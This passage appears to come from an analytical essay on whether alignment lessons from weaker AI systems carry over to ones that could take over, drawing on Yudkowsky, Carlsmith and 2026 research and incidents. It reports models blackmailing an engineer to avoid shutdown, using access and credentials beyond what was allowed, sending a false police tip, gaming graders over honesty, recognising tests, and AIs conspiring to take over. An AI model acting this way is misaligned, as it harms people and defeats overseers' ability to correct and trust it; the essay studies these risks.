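*Irretrievability* also rejects the version of the plan in which the guards are rivals and so might not need to be good. Yudkowsky compares it to hoping that several poisons will neutralize each other. He expects superintelligences to negotiate with one another and divide the gains rather than follow a legal order that people had set up. If none of them cared about people, they would have no reason to leave the Earth and its sunlight out of the deal.

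Carlsmith sees the same danger. If people need AIs B, C and D to restrain A, the four may be able to take over together. But they would have to agree to do it, and people might be able to stop them from communicating privately. People could also get some protection from AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own, or from ordinary technology they can check. Carlsmith thinks preventing coordination could be an important defense against AIs only somewhat smarter than people, but that it looks difficult with highly superintelligent ones. Yudkowsky's objection is about superintelligences, so it is less of a problem for a plan that uses weaker AIs to buy time.

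### AIs that do the alignment research

Many people hope to have AIs work on alignment during that time. In the follow-up session, Adams asked whether an almost superintelligent AI could explain how to solve the problem. Yudkowsky called it "a chicken and egg scenario", because a superintelligence could give the right answer if it wanted to, but people would have to solve alignment first to make it want to.

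Yudkowsky also thought alignment was one of the worst tasks to give an AI. The AI would have to think about people, computers and intelligent adversaries, and it would be hard to tell whether it was lying. People could check a claim about the strength of sapphire much more easily. He would rather get an AI's help with a narrower subject, such as nanotechnology, and use the results to stop the next developer's AI from destroying the world. He parodies the plan to use AI for alignment in *Irretrievability*, where France kidnaps a German baby and raises him to answer questions. France hopes that at some age he will be able to predict what Germany will do but won't yet have thought of lying.

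The chicken-and-egg reply works well against asking a superintelligence for help but is less convincing against using weaker AIs, because people might be able to check these AIs' work and limit the harm they could do. Carlsmith thinks that if developers handle the first dangerous system safely, its labor could help a lot with the next one. Marks complains that Yudkowsky points out ways work with weaker AIs could be useless but rarely discusses the best reasons to expect it to help.

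In the comments on his essay, someone asked Yudkowsky about a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase used by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky thought such a system might not be able to align its successor, but he would count it as a victory if it could stabilize the world and was smart enough to notice when it couldn't align the next system.

Jackson Wagner, the former aerospace engineer who gave the cubesat figures, looked for a thorough public case against automated alignment research and found none, so he sketched the objections himself. Making other AIs more capable may be much easier for AIs than aligning them, in which case developers would have to hold back while alignment research caught up. The research might also need an AI that was already very capable and well aligned. Or AIs might become useful for alignment research only after they were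 able to take over.

Wagner was still fairly hopeful. He doubted that any one engineer could have designed everything for the Apollo missions, even with centuries to do it, but a large organization managed it. Many AIs of roughly human ability, checking one another's work, might likewise produce research that none could do alone. But he worried that such a system could seem to work well until one of the AIs was clever enough to exploit it, and by then people would already trust its results.

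Another commenter pointed out that this plan makes it unclear which event is the critical try. It could be the whole process of handing the research over, the first moment when the AIs could take over if they all conspired, or the launch of the superintelligence they design. The commenter thought most of the difficulty lay in handing over to AIs that would do a good job. If so, people need to know before anyone builds a superintelligence whether AIs will do careful, honest research when nobody can fully check it.

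## What recent AI systems show about whether lessons carry over

If the dispute is mostly about how much people can learn before a critical try, as Marks argues, recent AI systems are the best available evidence. None of them could take over, so they can't settle how a system capable of it would behave. But they have changed a great deal since *AGI Ruin* came out in 2022. Many chatbots have become agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, and that change tested older safety methods.

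### From chatbots to agents

At first, safety training that had been enough for chatbots did not carry over to agents, which can use tools. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put models from across the industry into fictional ethical dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced this kind of behavior in Claude 4 largely to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools.

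Mars Observer failed because of a similar distribution shift, but Anthropic found the fault in its model through a made-up story and could try again. Kutasov and colleagues tested repairs on older models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three invented situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The obvious fix, training the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant had behaved well, only cut the rate of misbehavior from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values cut the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this material cut it to about 1%.

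The researchers then tried examples much less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only had to give advice. This also brought the rate down to about 1%, with roughly one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model did better on a broader automated check for misbehavior. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

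This is good evidence that a lesson can carry over from one kind of situation to another, since giving advice is quite different from acting. But both situations were harmless, and the models were of similar ability. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable. They also don't think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

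Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. This didn't mean the problem was gone, because in situations far from that training, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the broader training.

A model that behaves well in training can behave differently elsewhere. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but first trained each on documents discussing a different description of how it should behave. The models could end up with different values. Developers can use this to steer a model, but it also means they can't infer a model's values from the examples it has learned to imitate.

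Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This was seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, and the two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious fix was narrow, and they had to experiment a good deal to find a broader one. With a system able to take over, developers might not have the chance to experiment until they found a broader fix.

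### Behaving well for the grader

Companies train many of their models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A model could learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which one it learned.

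In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other on documents with those preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

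| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader much more closely, sometimes while acknowledging the conflict in its written reasoning. The researchers saw a similar trend in 14 coding tests about trivial preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. When the conflict was between users' and developers' preferences, with no grader involved, the model's choices changed much less over the training run. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model. Its behavior moved 33 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference on average, but 86 points in versions that had learned to cheat on tests.

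These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The strength of the trend also varied from test to test, and a model that seeks good grades doesn't necessarily seek power. The tendency is still worrying because it grew during training meant to make the model more capable. If a system behaves well only to get a good grade, its good behavior gives little reason to trust it once it is strong enough to ignore or take control of the grader. Yudkowsky makes the same point with his example of the ten-dollar loan.

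Still, the researchers found this fault in a system that couldn't do much harm with it, and other developers can now look for it during training. Christiano and Marks expect earlier systems to be useful in this way. But the method may become less reliable as models improve. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models recognizing simpler versions of the test, including one that sided with users because it thought graders would reward that.

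### Better scores and more suspicion

Anthropic's recent results on unsafe behavior look very good. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported on tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from everything else. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic said makes its real-world behavior harder to predict.

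The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December that a pre-release version had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That was a different test, so we can't use the result to work out how much of the fall from 39% to 3.1% is real improvement. Better training could explain the fall, and so could evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. The model's suspicion doesn't rule out better training, because a well-behaved model can also suspect that it is being tested.

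It would help to compare cases where the model suspects a test with cases where it doesn't. But if the model considers that possibility in 96% of runs, a thousand runs would include only about 40 in which it doesn't. Even those 40 would be doubtful if the model could consider the possibility without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning.

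Anthropic had met this problem before. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on the insides of AI models, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on the company's misalignment tests but had realized when it was being tested. Anthropic had also trained this model on situations resembling its blackmail test. So researchers found at least two reasons to distrust its good scores.

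Lindsey's team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Such monitors could show whether a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, and people would have time to improve them on systems that can't take over. But someone would eventually have to rely on them with a system that could take over, and it isn't clear how anyone could check beforehand that they still worked.

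Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, judged in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but he remained very worried about the future. Someone could accept every favorable result on current models and still share his worry about later ones.

### Warnings and responses

Trial and error also depends on people noticing faults and acting on them. Yudkowsky predicted that weaker AIs would kill fewer than a million people before superintelligence kills everyone. That leaves room for many smaller warnings, but he didn't expect them to help much. In the *Full Transcript*, he doubted that American health agencies had even learned from COVID-19 to let hospitals use their own tests to detect a new disease. He also imagined robotic cars crashing into one another and killing a hundred thousand people. He thought that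 nobody would blame general AI and that the resulting rules would be about cars.

Yudkowsky's forecast is hard to test because people could only observe it failing, since nobody would survive if it came true. The incidents of 2026 give better evidence about his view of institutions because they involved the general-purpose systems he was worried about.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of Claude's activity. In August, while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, it realized the search had missed some.

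Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident that turned up in the missing records. It had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. That result is reassuring, but the search came after Anthropic had developed and released further models.

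In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration and also two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both problems in documents published with earlier models. So the developers had noticed these faults but had not fixed them before taking the next step.

Anthropic's account had earlier been less frank. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, it attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration rather than to misaligned goals. The letter is the subject of one of nine complaints about the company by the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the complaints and a reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, who agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. Calvin also complained that Anthropic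 had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended that change as necessary for flexibility.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more incidents, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behavior much less severe than in the earlier cybersecurity incidents. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

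Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI had gone further in September, after one of its research models gained limited internet access. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it described what it had changed:

- Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers that contain it.
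- A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- Staff must make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough, and review a model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release.

These responses took weeks, whereas Congress took 28 years to pass an effective law on steamboat boilers. Yudkowsky's comparison with COVID-19 looks too pessimistic here. But the companies were changing their own procedures after small incidents, which is easier than getting a whole industry to change.

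Most of the repairs also restrict what the models can do rather than change what they are inclined to do. Such containment makes failures less critical, and it could work on a misaligned system. But testing a model without internet access is less realistic, so its first use with full access becomes more of a first try. The 35-second halt could also fail as Viking 1's radio link did, if a fault affected the halt system itself.

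### Less time between steps

A delay of several months matters more if AI is improving quickly. From August to October 2026, METR staff at Anthropic held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which come from an index combining scores on many benchmarks.

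If a step means a fixed gain on this index, doubling the rate halves the time between steps. The last column shows the result for each estimate.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before | Time for a gain that used to take 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result from other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 times | 10.9 months |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | 8.6 months |
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times | 6.3 months |
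| Anthropic's models, top of the 95% interval | 2.8 times | 4.3 months |

On the main estimate, AI progressed about as much in the seven months before Anthropic found its January incident as it used to in thirteen. METR itself said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x. The index covers tasks with clear instructions and clear measures of success, so it may be a poor guide to how quickly models are becoming able to take over.

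Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. It also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's reason is understandable, but the redactions mean that other companies and governments can't easily learn from what METR saw.

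Anthropic's public and private accounts also differed. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

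METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven research. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. In this case the warning came before the danger, though METR's review suggests it could have come sooner.

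METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If AI speeds up alignment research equally, developers might get as many rounds of repair per step as before. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Claude worked by itself on ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and privacy violations, and for all ten it found training methods that improved benchmark scores without making the models less capable.

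But a narrow repair looks best on benchmarks, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Finding out whether it works elsewhere may still take months of use, and AI may not much shorten the time needed to investigate incidents or agree on new rules. If AI speeds up only the benchmark work, developers could finish more repairs per step but know less about each one.

Christiano, who argued in 2022 that people could learn from systems too weak to be fatal, now sees little time left. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Four months earlier, Højmark and colleagues had measured a tendency of this kind in a model that was already out of date.
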